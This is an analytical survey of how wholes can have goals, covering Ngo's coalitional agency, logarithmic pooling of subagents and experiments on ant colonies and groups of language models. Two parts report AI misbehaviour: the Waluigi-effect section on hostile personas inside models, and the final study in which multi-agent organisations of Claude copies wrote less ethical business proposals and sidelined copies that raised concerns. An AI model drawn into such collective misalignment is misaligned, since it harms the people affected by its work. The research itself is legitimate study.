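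A larger gap is that the probe shows only what someone can read from the model's internal activity, and the model may not use that information to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and then only at the text of the map or just before the answer. The planarian experiments provide stronger evidence on this point, because changing the worms' voltage pattern changed the bodies they rebuilt.

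The experiment answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case. Internal evidence can favour one explanation of a mistake over another when behaviour alone cannot, even though the researchers chose the goal, the categories on the map and the probe. The method would be harder to apply to a nested system, because the inside of the whole consists of its parts, and none of them has to contain the whole's goal. In the program with an actor and a critic, one component predicts rewards and the other picks the largest prediction, so a researcher who examined only one of them would not find the goal of maximising reward.

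## The whole as a coalition of its parts

If a whole consists of parts with their own goals, we could try to explain what it does by describing how the parts make decisions together. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed such an account in 2025 and called it coalitional agency. He describes an agent as a group of subagents that cooperate and compete, with each subagent made of smaller ones, and so on. Minsky's *The Society of Mind* had already described a mind as a collection of small agents. Ngo emphasises that subagents with conflicting interests may lie to each other, so they need a way of making decisions that gives each a reason to be honest.

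### Procedures for subagents that may lie

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities may give one of them all the cake, as we saw earlier. Ngo adds that the agent first has to find out their utilities. Usually it can only ask, and if it gives more cake to whoever enjoys cake more, both have a reason to exaggerate how much they enjoy it.

He therefore suggests that subagents would form a coalition around an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each participant does best by following the rules honestly. His model is the method of sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice values the chocolate half at 6 and the vanilla half at 4, while Bob values them at 3 and 7. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, she can guarantee herself 5 by cutting the cake into two pieces that she values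 equally, say five sixths of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob then takes the second piece, which he values at 7.5.

If Alice does know Bob's tastes, she can do better by offering him slightly more than five sevenths of the vanilla. He will slightly prefer that to the rest of the cake, leaving her a piece worth about 7.1 to her. Cut-and-choose protects both of them, but an honest cut isn't always Alice's best move.

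Ngo lists other simple procedures. The subagents could each have sole control of one type of decision, pick a decider at random, vote between two options, or let one subagent choose which other to put in charge. He thinks subagents would bargain over procedures because they can't foresee every choice they will face. An agreement on outcomes would have to specify what to do in every possible situation, whereas a procedure such as cut-and-choose also works in cases nobody foresaw.

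A commenter objected that incentive compatibility rules out very little. If people lie to a procedure in a predictable way, one can build a new procedure that takes their true answers and replaces them with the lies they would have told. People then do best by answering honestly, and the outcome is the same as before. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means we can't predict what a coalition will do just from knowing that its procedure rewards honesty.

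### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also uses active inference to analyze coalitions. He proposes a separate mechanism for each of three tasks, because subagents could exaggerate their confidence to sway the average of their predictions.

For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. A share in "it will rain" pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 0.6, a subagent that puts the chance of rain at 80% expects to gain 0.2 by buying it. Subagents that predict well become richer and so have more influence on later prices, and they can specialise in the subjects they know best. They can also profit by removing contradictions. If "rain" costs 0.6 and "no rain" costs 0.5, a subagent can sell one share of each for 1.1 and pay out only 1.

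A market is less suitable for choosing actions than for making predictions. A subagent can profit by predicting any one part of a complicated plan, but to make the plan happen it has to coordinate every part. The agent therefore has to commit to a single plan. If it picks the one with the highest claimed value, every subagent has a reason to overstate the value of its own. Ngo suggests an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the resulting reward. A subagent that bids 7 for a plan worth 4 loses 3, so it has no reason to bid more than it expects to earn.

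The agent must decide what reward a plan earns in the auction, but its subagents may disagree about values. A market can't settle that disagreement because no later event shows who was right. Ngo therefore proposes random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord suggested for moral decisions. Each subagent votes for its favourite option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The vote produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent can score a plan by how closely its likely results match that distribution. Because the method uses chance, it is also not subject to Arrow's theorem, under which no deterministic rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

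Random ballots encourage subagents to compromise. Suppose two subagents with equal votes are deciding how to spend an evening. One values a concert at 10, dinner with friends at 8 and staying at home at 0. The other values staying at home at 10, dinner at 8 and the concert at 0. If each votes for its favourite, each can expect 5, but if both vote for dinner, each gets 8. Ngo expects pairs of subagents to make such deals, and then pairs of pairs, until they form a hierarchy of coalitions.

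But each subagent has a reason to break the deal. If the first votes for dinner and the second votes for staying at home, the second can expect 9 and the first only 4. The subagents are in the same position as the two cells that each do better by dividing, so the compromise requires a binding agreement. Another weakness, Ngo notes, is that subagents can start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

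### From a procedure to an agent

Ngo concedes that a decision procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own. It only turns the subagents' beliefs and goals into a decision. Kulveit raised the same problem about social choice theory, and it means that the account so far fails the same-type test. Using a random ballot makes it harder to ascribe a goal to the coalition, because preferring the ballot to every option it might select violates independence, as did the earlier preference for tossing a coin to decide who gets the medicine.

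Ngo conjectures that if subagents that maximise expected utility bargained over which procedure to adopt, they would in many cases settle on something like his combination of market, auction and vote. An observer could then take the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals.

He has not proved this and describes the work as vague and tentative. He offers as evidence Critch's result that parties who disagree about the facts should let their influence depend on whose predictions come true. This resembles a prediction market, in which good forecasters become richer. But the parties know each other's beliefs and can rely on a machine to keep their agreement, and Critch's result gives no reason to expect an auction or a random ballot.

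Ngo discusses the need for binding agreements in an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, which concerns how an agent's goals change as it learns. The essay treats each goal as a subagent that protects its own interests, and assumes that goals bargain with a higher-level aim of making the whole set more systematic. A childhood goal can then keep some influence over an adult because it secured that influence early.

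Nothing outside the agent enforces such a bargain, and a later self that knows more will often see the earlier commitment as a mistake. Ngo suggests, as an idea to investigate, that a symmetry between past and future selves might hold the agreement together. If I break my past self's commitments, I have little reason to expect my future self to keep mine, so at each stage of life I benefit from a habit of loyalty to earlier stages. This requires subagents that can reason about their own future, so it is much more plausible for a person's ambitions than for cells.

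### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a formal account of agents made of agents. It represents each agent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, and leaves out markets and auctions. As in active inference, an outcome's utility to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it.

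There are two standard ways to pool several distributions into one. A linear pool is their weighted average. A logarithmic pool multiplies them together, using the weights as powers, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two agents with weights β₁ and β₂ that sum to 1, the logarithmic pool gives outcome *o* the probability

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)<sup>β₁</sup> × *P*₂(*o*)<sup>β₂</sup> / *Z*,

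where *Z* is the number that makes the total equal 1.

A linear pool is equivalent to picking one agent at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and letting it decide, so an outcome that one agent finds unacceptable can still happen if another agent likes it. In a logarithmic pool, any agent can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

The logarithmic pool is also closely connected to Harsanyi's theorem. If each agent's utility is its log probability, then adding the utilities with weights β₁ and β₂ and converting the sum back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool. The formal account is therefore a version of the weighted sum, and the theory does not specify the weights. The account passes the same-type test because the pool is itself a distribution and can enter a larger pool. Pooling in stages gives the same result as pooling all the subagents at once, as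 long as the weights match.

### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues ask when joining a coalition benefits all its members. An agent's welfare is the average of the log probabilities it assigns to outcomes, weighted by each outcome's chance of happening. Those chances come from the agent's own distribution if it acts alone, and from the coalition's pooled distribution if it joins. The agent gains from joining if its welfare is higher under the pooled distribution.

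Suppose two friends go walking every weekend, to the lake, the hill or the forest. The first gives these places probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the second gives them 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the two probabilities for each place and takes the square root. The results are 0.90 for the lake and about 0.046 for each of the others. These add up to about 0.992, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a pool of about 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046. Each friend's welfare rises from −0.386 alone to −0.381 in the pool.

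The gain is small, and it comes from multiplying the friends' probabilities rather than averaging them. The friends agree about the lake but disagree about the hill and the forest, so multiplying makes the lake more likely, and the other two less likely, than a simple average would. That average, the linear pool, gives the lake 0.90 and the hill and the forest 0.05 each, and under it each friend's welfare falls to −0.403.

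The linear pool fails in every case. Lee and colleagues prove that if the members' distributions are not all identical, at least one member is worse off in a linear pool than alone. The change in a member's welfare is

*H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − *D*[*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A weighted average of different distributions is always more spread out than they are on average. Averaged over the members, the first two terms therefore give a negative number, and subtracting the divergence can only lower it further.

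This result is a problem for Ngo's proposal, because a random ballot without deals is a linear pool of the votes. If we measure welfare this way, a coalition that chooses its values by random ballot can't benefit all its members unless they first agree to change their votes.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either. The pooled probability of the first outcome always lies between the two members' probabilities. If they give it 80% and 90%, the pool with equal weights gives it about 86%. Both members favour that outcome, so the first gains 0.079 from the rise above 80%, and the second loses 0.094 from the fall below 90%. If they give it 20% and 90%, the pool gives it 60%, and both lose because the outcome each one favours becomes less likely.

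With three or more outcomes, all members can gain, as the two friends do. The general construction works the same way. Every member is nearly certain of one shared outcome and gives a small probability to a private outcome that the others consider very unlikely. The pool then almost eliminates the private outcomes.

In some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Suppose three friends each give 98% to a different place and divide the rest equally between the other two. Each friend gains only if the pool gives their favourite more than 98%, which is possible for at most one of them. Lee and colleagues show that members also generally can't all gain if they are only slight variations on the distribution they pool to. No member can gain from a pool that makes every outcome equally likely.

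### Splitting a member

A coalition that benefits its members may still harm the members' own parts. Suppose the friend who prefers the hill to the forest consists of two equally weighted subagents, one that hates the forest and one that quite likes it. The first subagent's probabilities are proportional to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.003, and the second's to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.3. The geometric mean of 0.003 and 0.3 is 0.03, so pooling the two gives exactly the friend's original distribution.

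| Agent | Lake, hill, forest | Welfare alone | Welfare in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 0.900, 0.070, 0.030 | −0.386 | −0.381 |
| Subagent that hates the forest | 0.925, 0.072, 0.003 | −0.279 | −0.460 |
| Subagent that likes the forest | 0.709, 0.055, 0.236 | −0.745 | −0.513 |
| Second friend | 0.900, 0.030, 0.070 | −0.386 | −0.381 |

Replacing the friend with these two subagents leaves the coalition's pool unchanged. But the pool assigns the forest a probability of 0.046, about 15 times what the first subagent assigns it, and that subagent's welfare falls from −0.279 to −0.460, while the other's rises. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that any group whose members all gain can be split in some way that leaves a subagent worse off. So a coalition can benefit all its members without benefiting all their parts, as when a person is better off in a group but one of that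 person's desires is worse off.

The same friend could be made of entirely different subagents. One might give the lake, the hill and the forest probabilities of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90. Pooling it equally with a subagent that gives the lake 0.997 produces the first friend's distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that one can split any distribution that gives every option a nonzero probability into any number of different subagents. One can even choose some of the subagents in advance, however unlike the whole they are, and then find others to balance them.

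This flexibility lets us describe a person as a combination of hunger, ambition, friendship and any number of other desires. It also means that we can't infer the parts of the whole from its goal. To find out whether one of the first friend's parts loves forests, an observer needs evidence other than the friend's overall preferences.

### A coalition inside a language model

Lee and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks, including large language models, which produce a probability for each possible next word. They mainly apply it to the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to draw out. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's good-natured Luigi.

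In one analysis, the model is a logarithmic pool of personas, and training gives a helpful persona more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same. Some other change must then cancel the effect of the extra weight. If the weights on the other helpful personas do not fall, the weight on at least one opposing persona must rise. Similarly, a ship's crew that gives a daring officer more say but must keep nearly the same course has to give a cautious officer more say too.

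The result depends on that requirement, because the hostile persona need not grow if training may change overall behaviour freely. A second theorem shows that when training may change the model only by a limited amount, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more, to a first approximation, than only strengthening the helpful one. Lee and colleagues caution that their personas are components of a mathematical model and need not match anything researchers could identify inside a real network. This caution is necessary because one can split the same distribution in so many ways.

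### Log probability as a stand-in for a goal

All these results depend on treating log probability as what an agent wants. Lee and colleagues justify this by pointing out that training adjusts a language model to maximise the log probability of the text it sees. They therefore take log probability to be the utility that the network implicitly maximises.

But training changes the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas the welfare measure keeps the agent's probabilities fixed and varies the outcomes. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 90% gets a better score when it rains, but it doesn't follow that the forecaster wants it to rain.

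The measure also implies that agents are usually dissatisfied with their own behaviour. If the first friend went to the lake every weekend, that friend's welfare would be −0.105, compared with −0.386 from following the friend's own distribution. The friend would therefore gain by joining a more extreme version of themselves. With equal weights, a partner whose probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the friend's own would raise the friend's welfare to −0.124. Lee and colleagues use a construction of this kind in one of their proofs. The dissatisfaction makes sense if the friend always wants to go to the lake and sometimes chooses badly, but not if the friend likes variety and wants to go nine weekends out of ten.

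Log probability also treats reliable choice as strong desire. An agent that chooses more consistently has more extreme probabilities, which pull the pool further towards its favourite, so subagents have a reason to lie about their probabilities. In the example where two members give an outcome 20% and 90%, the pool gives it 60%. If the first member claims to give it 1%, the pool falls to about 23%. Lee and colleagues take the members' distributions as given, so their theory doesn't deal with the dishonesty that led Ngo to look for incentive-compatible procedures.

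Another problem is the standard members use to judge the coalition. For the two-cell organism, we can turn each cell's payoffs into probabilities as we did for active inference. The equally weighted logarithmic pool then gives the highest probability, 53%, to both cells holding, so the pool represents a goal of health. But joining lowers each cell's welfare from −0.93 to −1.59, so by this measure neither cell should join.

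Each cell loses because the measure compares the pool with the cell's own distribution, which favours dividing while the other cell holds. The two cells can't both get that outcome. If they don't cooperate, both divide and each has a welfare of −3.05, so the pool is much better for both. A better measure would compare joining with the likely result of not joining, which depends on what the other members would do. That comparison is standard in game theory, and the theory of pooling would need something like it to explain why coalitions form.

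### Coalitions and dictators

A different objection, from one critic, is that coalitions will not last because subagents that work together closely enough turn into parts of a machine that serves a single purpose. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, some of which catch prey while others digest it or reproduce. They depend on each other so completely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour without knowing it is a colony. The same critic points out that a simple chess program searches for good moves using a fixed scoring rule and has no subagents, so an agent doesn't have to be a coalition.

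The critic also thinks that bargaining subagents might pick a leader at random and obey it, after which the whole would maximise the leader's utility. Ngo replies that this is very inefficient. In the example of the two subagents planning their evening, a random leader gives each an expected 5, while dinner with friends gives each 8. But if they were only dividing a cake, and each valued its share in proportion to its size, a random leader would waste nothing. So Ngo's reply is strongest when the subagents have a good compromise available.

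However, an efficient compromise doesn't require a coalition. An agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of the two utilities would also choose dinner, which scores 16, while either alternative scores 10. A commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that two merging AI systems should want a Pareto optimal outcome, which they can get by maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that such deals break down when the parties can lie about what they want or back out once they see they will get nothing. His case for coalitions therefore depends on bargaining being imperfect, and it weakens as subagents get better at observing and binding one another.

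Ngo accepts that countries often become dictatorships but claims that those that do tend to lose out to those that don't. Another participant in the debate replied that this may hold only while rulers need their people's work, and that machines able to do most jobs could make dictatorships competitive again. Neither offered systematic evidence, and what is true of states applies only loosely to the parts of a mind or a body.

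Coalitions can also decay without a dictator. *Coalitional agency* refers to the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organisational rot, in which the divisions between parts of an organisation break down and it works less and less well. A coalition is prone to this because many subagents have a say in each decision. Clear boundaries between their responsibilities or an occasional reorganisation might help, but subagents have little reason to trust a reorganisation that comes from the top. A commenter suggested giving subagents a say instead, because those shut out of a decision may find ways around the boundaries, and including them could lead to better compromises.

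### Predictions across scales

Ngo wants a scale-free theory, meaning one that applies equally to the parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. He expects to find one because agents at these levels seem to him to behave similarly. Critics doubt both that the levels are so similar and that a theory covering all of them would predict much.

If every agent consisted of agents, the division would never end, but Ngo accepts that it stops at subagents with very narrow tasks. A subagent for picking up a cup might score 1 if it has the cup within a second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. With so little time to plan, a planner hardly differs from a fixed habit. Simple utility functions can describe such subagents, so the theory has a lowest level at which coalitions no longer explain anything.

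Agency may also be missing at levels in between. One critic notes that a kidney seems less like an independent agent than the cells it is made of, and that the transistors in a computer are not agents even if the program they run is one. A scale-free theory would have to predict where agents appear in a hierarchy. The theory of pooling can't do that, because it can represent almost any distribution as a coalition.

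Natural selection gives a reason to expect differences between levels. The parts of an animal survive or die together, so selection favours cooperation among them, while the members of a human community can succeed at each other's expense. A commenter drew two rough predictions from this. Agents should plan about as far ahead as it would take competitors to replace them, so companies will make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt them within ten years. Agents should also cooperate on about the scale at which selection acts, as ants do within a colony. Both predictions depend on facts about a particular level, which a scale-free theory leaves out. Even with those facts, the commenter thought, the predictions would not explain how millions of people cooperate to run a space programme.

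Ngo defends the idea mainly by arguing that a coalition describes an agent with limited abilities better than a single utility function does. Such an agent uses several incompatible ways of thinking about the world. One subagent may produce an ingenious plan while another objects that such plans usually fail, even though it can't find the flaw. Forcing both into one set of concepts would tend to lose some of what each knows. He expects the two descriptions to agree only for agents far better at planning than any that exist.

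Coalitional agency might be testable, because a coalition should behave differently from a single maximiser when its subagents understand a problem in different terms. But Ngo has not specified how its behaviour would differ. He acknowledges that the theory needs much more mathematics, and suggests starting by working out which structures subagents would agree on under which conditions.

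## Whether a whole can have a goal that its parts lack

Accounts differ on whether a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. If the whole's utility is a weighted sum of its parts' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, it can never choose something that all its parts oppose. Biologists such as Levin allow goals that only the whole has, such as the number of heads a flatworm regrows. Accounts based on an observer's model also allow such goals, since a learning program can pursue reward even though neither its actor nor its critic does.

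The claim that a whole has a goal its parts lack comes in a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, no part has the goal, but the parts' goals and organisation together determine it. In the strong version, even someone who knew all the parts' goals and how the parts were organised could not work out the goal of the whole.

### Committees and the discursive dilemma

*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) uses the example of a three-member university committee deciding whether to give a lecturer tenure, a permanent post. The members agree that the lecturer should get tenure if and only if the lecturer is both a good researcher and a good teacher. They hold the following opinions.

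| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each committee member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for tenure and then refuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. His *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a similar case from the courts, in which a retrial is due if either of two complaints is true. One judge accepts only the first complaint, another only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each complaint.

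Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting rule avoids such problems in general. When propositions are logically linked, a rule cannot do all of the following:

- work for any consistent opinions the members may have;
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions;
- count all members equally;
- decide every proposition in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that proposition.

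List and Pettit would give up the last condition. The lecturer then gets tenure if the committee gives priority to its votes on research and teaching, but not if it gives priority to its vote on tenure. Two committees whose members hold identical opinions can therefore reach opposite decisions. List and Pettit infer that such a group has attitudes of its own, and that we should treat it as an agent because this helps us predict what it does.

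A group can even accept something that every member rejects. Suppose tenure also requires being a good colleague, and each member thinks the lecturer fails a different one of the three conditions. All three members oppose tenure, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so a committee that decides by voting on each condition will grant it.

No member supports this decision, but it doesn't show that the group has a goal that no member has. All three want to give tenure to people who meet the conditions. They disagree about whether this lecturer meets them, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover groups whose members disagree about the facts.

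The weighted sum works less well when everyone agrees about the facts. In an invented example, a three-member town council is deciding whether to build a pool, a library and a park. Each member wants a different pair of projects. A project is worth 3 to a member who wants it and 0 to one who doesn't. The town can afford two projects, and building the third requires a tax that costs each member 4. If the council votes on each project separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and each member ends up with 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Building any two would avoid the tax and give one member 6 and the other two 3 each.

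The council has made every member worse off than necessary, as the two cells do when they both divide, so its choice doesn't maximize any positively weighted sum of the members' utilities. An observer who assumed that the council wants all three projects would predict its budget correctly, although no member wants all three.

One reply is that calling the council an agent adds nothing to the explanation, because anyone who knows what the members want and how they vote can work out what the council will build. This is a good objection to the strong version of the claim, but it doesn't refute the weak version, because the members' wishes and the voting rule together produce a choice that none of them wanted.

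Moen argues that even the procedure often makes no difference, because members who know how the others will vote can misreport their opinions. The table shows the committee's decision under each procedure.

| How the members vote | Research and teaching have priority | The tenure vote has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerely | Tenure | No tenure |
| Strategically, if they care most about the decision | No tenure | No tenure |
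| Strategically, if they care most about the reasons | Tenure | Tenure |

For example, member B thinks the lecturer is a good researcher but opposes tenure. If B cares most about the decision and the committee gives priority to research and teaching, B will claim that the research is poor. In the town council, a member who foresees the tax can similarly vote against a project they want and end up with 3 instead of 2.

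Strategic voting requires members who can predict one another's votes and are willing to misreport their own opinions. It therefore weakens List and Pettit's argument as applied to committees whose members know each other well, but it cannot explain away group decisions among cells or insects.

### Ant colonies choosing nests

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* choose a new nest without a leader. Scouts that find a promising site lead other ants there, and when enough ants have gathered, they begin carrying over the rest of the colony. Researchers can also make an ant choose a nest alone, then compare its choices with the colony's.

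Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 ant colonies chose between two nests. The ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. One nest was dark with a wide entrance and the other was bright with a narrow entrance, and the colonies split roughly equally between them. The researchers then added a decoy, a nest similar to one of the two but worse, for instance even brighter.

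A decoy, an option that resembles one of the alternatives but is worse, often distorts the choices of people and other animals. Suppose a chooser picks each of two nests half the time, and a decoy is then added that attracts 10% of the choices. If the chooser's relative preference between the original nests stays the same, each should now get 45%. If the decoy distorts the choice, the chooser might instead pick the nest that resembles it 60% of the time and the other 30%. The decoys had no effect on the colonies.

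Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that decoys shifted the preferences of lone ants more than those of colonies. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports a similar difference in decision time. A choice between two nearly equal nests should be quick, because picking the wrong one does little harm. Lone ants took longer when the nests were similar, but colonies decided faster.

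One likely explanation is that most workers in a colony visit only one of the nests, and those that never see the decoy can't compare anything with it. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested models of this kind, in which the chooser either compares options directly or evaluates them in parallel. According to National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices*, colonies are better at choosing between closely matched sites, but single ants are better when the difference is obvious.

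A utility function requires consistent preferences, so on the utility account these results mean that a colony may have a utility function over nests while a lone ant has none. Harsanyi's theorem wouldn't apply in that case, because it assumes that the parts have utility functions to add up. But lone ants and colonies both look for dark nests with narrow entrances, so the colony has the same goal as its ants and pursues it more consistently.

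### Synergy in groups of language models

Groups of language models allow closer tests, because researchers can rerun the same members under different instructions. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, play a guessing game. Each copy proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't communicate and aren't told how many others are playing. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

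Riedl tested the groups for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, if two people each toss a coin, neither coin alone tells us whether the two match, but together they do. One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*₁₀; *V*′)],

where *V* is the group's current error, *V*′ is its error in the next round and *X*₁ to *X*₁₀ are the members' current guesses. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do, even after adding up what each guess tells us on its own. Members that duplicate one another lower the score, because the formula subtracts the same information several times.

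Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each copy a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. After a correction for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions. But the guesses of three members, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only under the third set of instructions. Riedl interprets this as a change from a collection of individuals to an integrated group.

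The evidence for that change is mixed. Groups given the last set of instructions did not succeed significantly more often than the others, and a third member's guess added almost nothing to what the most informative pair already provided. In an earlier version of the test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a score significant at the 5% level. A well-calibrated test would find about 5% by chance, so the evidence for synergy comes from pooling results from many groups. Riedl also notes that the study used only one game and that information is hard to estimate from short games. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one, Llama 8B, mostly failed to stop the swings.

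*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes synergy as a general test for emergence. Riedl and Rosas count a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what to count as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to predict it.

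However, a system can have synergy without having a goal, as the two coins do. In the guessing game, every copy was told to reach the target, so each one already had the group's goal, though none had the division of labour on its own.

### Preferences that appear in a population

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, came closer to finding a goal that no member has. In their game, members of a population meet in pairs, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain if the words match and lose if they don't. The researchers measured which word each model favoured before it had played, then simulated 1,000 games for populations of 24.

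Some populations of language models usually settled on the same word although their members had no initial preference. Others settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. When choosing between "her" and "his", four models had nearly identical leanings individually, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while populations of GPT and Llama settled on "his". Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, those that reached agreement always chose the same word.

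By Nagel's criteria, these populations seem to have a goal. They reach the favoured word from different starting points, and *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) adds that some Llama populations that had agreed on the weaker word later switched to the stronger one without any outside pressure. But a marble in a bowl would also meet these criteria. Members score the same whichever word wins, so a population does not act against them when it overturns their initial leaning, and a weighted sum of their utilities would be the same for either word.

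The populations' preferences also follow from how their members respond to one another. Flint and colleagues measured a single model's choices after every possible recent history and used these to calculate what a very large population would do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports similar success with agents deciding whether to share a post that their contacts had shared. An individual agent's responses predicted how far a post would spread, including the tipping points, but only when the predictions accounted for how many contacts an agent had. This supports the weak version of the claim and counts against the strong one, because the preference is present in how members react to one another, even though no member's first choice shows it.

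### Can a very large group want anything except to survive?

*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people are too large to share complex values. If such a group acts as an agent at all, its main goal is to survive.

The *Notes* argues that people can pursue complex values together only if they know what the others value and know that the others know it too. Members of a large group can't communicate enough to establish this, so they rely on a Schelling point, an option each person picks because they expect everyone else to pick it. The most reliable one is to keep the group roughly as it is. Smaller groups can have richer goals. The *Notes* gives the example of Kongō Gumi, a Japanese company that has existed for almost 1,500 years and was a fairly small family business for most of that time.

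The other evidence is a few examples, such as communist states that turned to nationalism and AI safety labs that turned to making AI more capable. Selection could explain these just as well as a shared goal could. Groups that neglect their own survival tend to disappear, so the ones we observe will mostly behave in ways that preserve them. Members may also want the group to survive because it pays their wages, in which case the parts have the goal too. Kongō Gumi lasted longer than almost any large organisation, although by this argument it had less need to make survival its main goal.

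The step from limited communication to a simple goal is also doubtful, because one public announcement can inform millions of people. After President Kennedy publicly proposed landing astronauts on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, hundreds of thousands of people worked toward that goal. A defender could reply that a small leadership held the detailed plan and most workers pursued narrower goals. Czechoslovakia is a more direct counterexample, since its parliament voted to dissolve the country at the end of 1992. But the Czech and Slovak republics continued, so a defender could say that the collectives that mattered had preserved themselves.

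Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, found that language-model agents can produce collective order while seeing only their immediate surroundings. Limited communication therefore doesn't always prevent coordination. But copies of one model already share dispositions, so they have less information to exchange than a group of people does.

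### Changing the goals or the organisation

An experiment could distinguish these views by changing the parts' goals and their organisation one at a time and comparing how well each change predicts what the whole does. If the weighted sum is right, a whole whose parts all share a goal should never work against that goal, however the parts are organised. A group's decision can be reversed by a new procedure, without any member changing their mind, if List and Pettit are right.

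Several studies of language models have run part of this experiment. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) kept the models and their roles the same and changed only the order in which they acted. With one small model, the share of cases the group approved ranged from about 37% to 96%. Changing the members can matter as much. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) placed different models in identical networks, and the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from almost none to almost all.

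*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) varied both the instructions given to copies of a model and the network connecting them. Sixteen copies searched a map for the highest payoff, and each could see its neighbours' results. Adding one sentence that told the copies to start at random places improved the group's payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst of eight networks. But the sentence changed the copies' strategy rather than their goal, and the range of organisations was narrow because every network gave each copy exactly three neighbours.

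Sometimes neither change is the better predictor. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a sum and a shared place to store notes, without telling either that the other existed. Both agents reported the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in another. With a private store for each agent, this fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. Keeping the shared store but removing an instruction to check it again before answering also stopped the coordination. Agents then read each other's notes in only 1 run of 50, down from all 50. The whole needed both the shared store and the habit of rechecking it, so asking which contributed more makes little sense here.

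*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full experiment. It compared single copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with organisations made of many copies, on tasks where profit conflicted with ethics. Human raters scored the ethics of their business proposals from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.72 for single copies and 0.38 for organisations. Managers had split the work into narrow tasks whose instructions left out ethics, and copies that raised concerns were often left off later emails. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of three settings, and most comparisons using OpenAI models showed no gap.

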